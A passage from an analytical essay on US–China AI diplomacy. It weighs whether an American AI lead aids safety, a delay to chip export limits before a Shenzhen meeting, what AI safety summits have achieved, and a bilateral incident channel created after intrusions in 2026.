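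Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the advantage may be smaller than it looks and pursuing it more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that espionage might let a rival copy the breakthrough. A country that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would also have a reason to attack first. A lead in AI could therefore make the United States less secure while its rivals believed it might become decisive.

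A lead also makes development safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. Anthropic did so when it delayed training its next model. The US government has mostly treated its lead as a reason not to slow down. If that continues, extending the lead from six months to 12 would give developers more time but no instruction to use it for precautions.

The United States could agree to warn China about a runaway AI agent, or to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, without giving up any of its lead in AI. A mutual pause or limits on computing power are much harder to decide on, because cheating could be decisive and nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably detect it. The argument for keeping a lead therefore justifies caution about a pause or computing limits, but it is a poor reason to avoid talks about warnings and nuclear weapons.

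The administration is trying to pursue both policies at once. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced licence requirements for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that Trump had put off tougher limits. He told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

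That remark is rare direct evidence that diplomacy influenced a decision about AI. But the decision concerned access to chips, and delaying the limits probably helped the trade relationship more than safety. Anyone who thinks the lead in AI keeps people safe would see the delay as a drawback of the talks.

### What the diplomacy has changed

The summits have the better record so far. They gave several companies a reason to publish safety frameworks by a particular date, and they probably helped government institutes get access to models before release. These changes in company behavior were modest and took place mainly in countries that were already on good terms.

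Diplomacy on AI between the United States and China has still produced mostly statements. There is no public evidence that either country has changed a weapon, a training run or a model release because of their agreements on AI. McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can currently support. The talks could still have prevented something that never became public, such as a misunderstanding, but there is no way to observe what would have happened without them.

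Diplomats also had little control over timing. The intrusions of July 2026 showed the United States and China what an incident channel would be for, and the two governments announced one ten weeks later. Trade negotiations were going well that autumn and the two leaders were already due to meet, so the intrusions may only have put the channel on an existing agenda. Unlike the 1963 nuclear test ban, which also followed a frightening event, the channel hasn't yet required either country to stop anything it was doing.

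Outsiders would be able to see some of the next steps, such as the two governments publishing the threshold for an alert, naming the officials who will answer one, or requiring their own companies to report incidents to them. Abiri suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks closer to decisions that companies make. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
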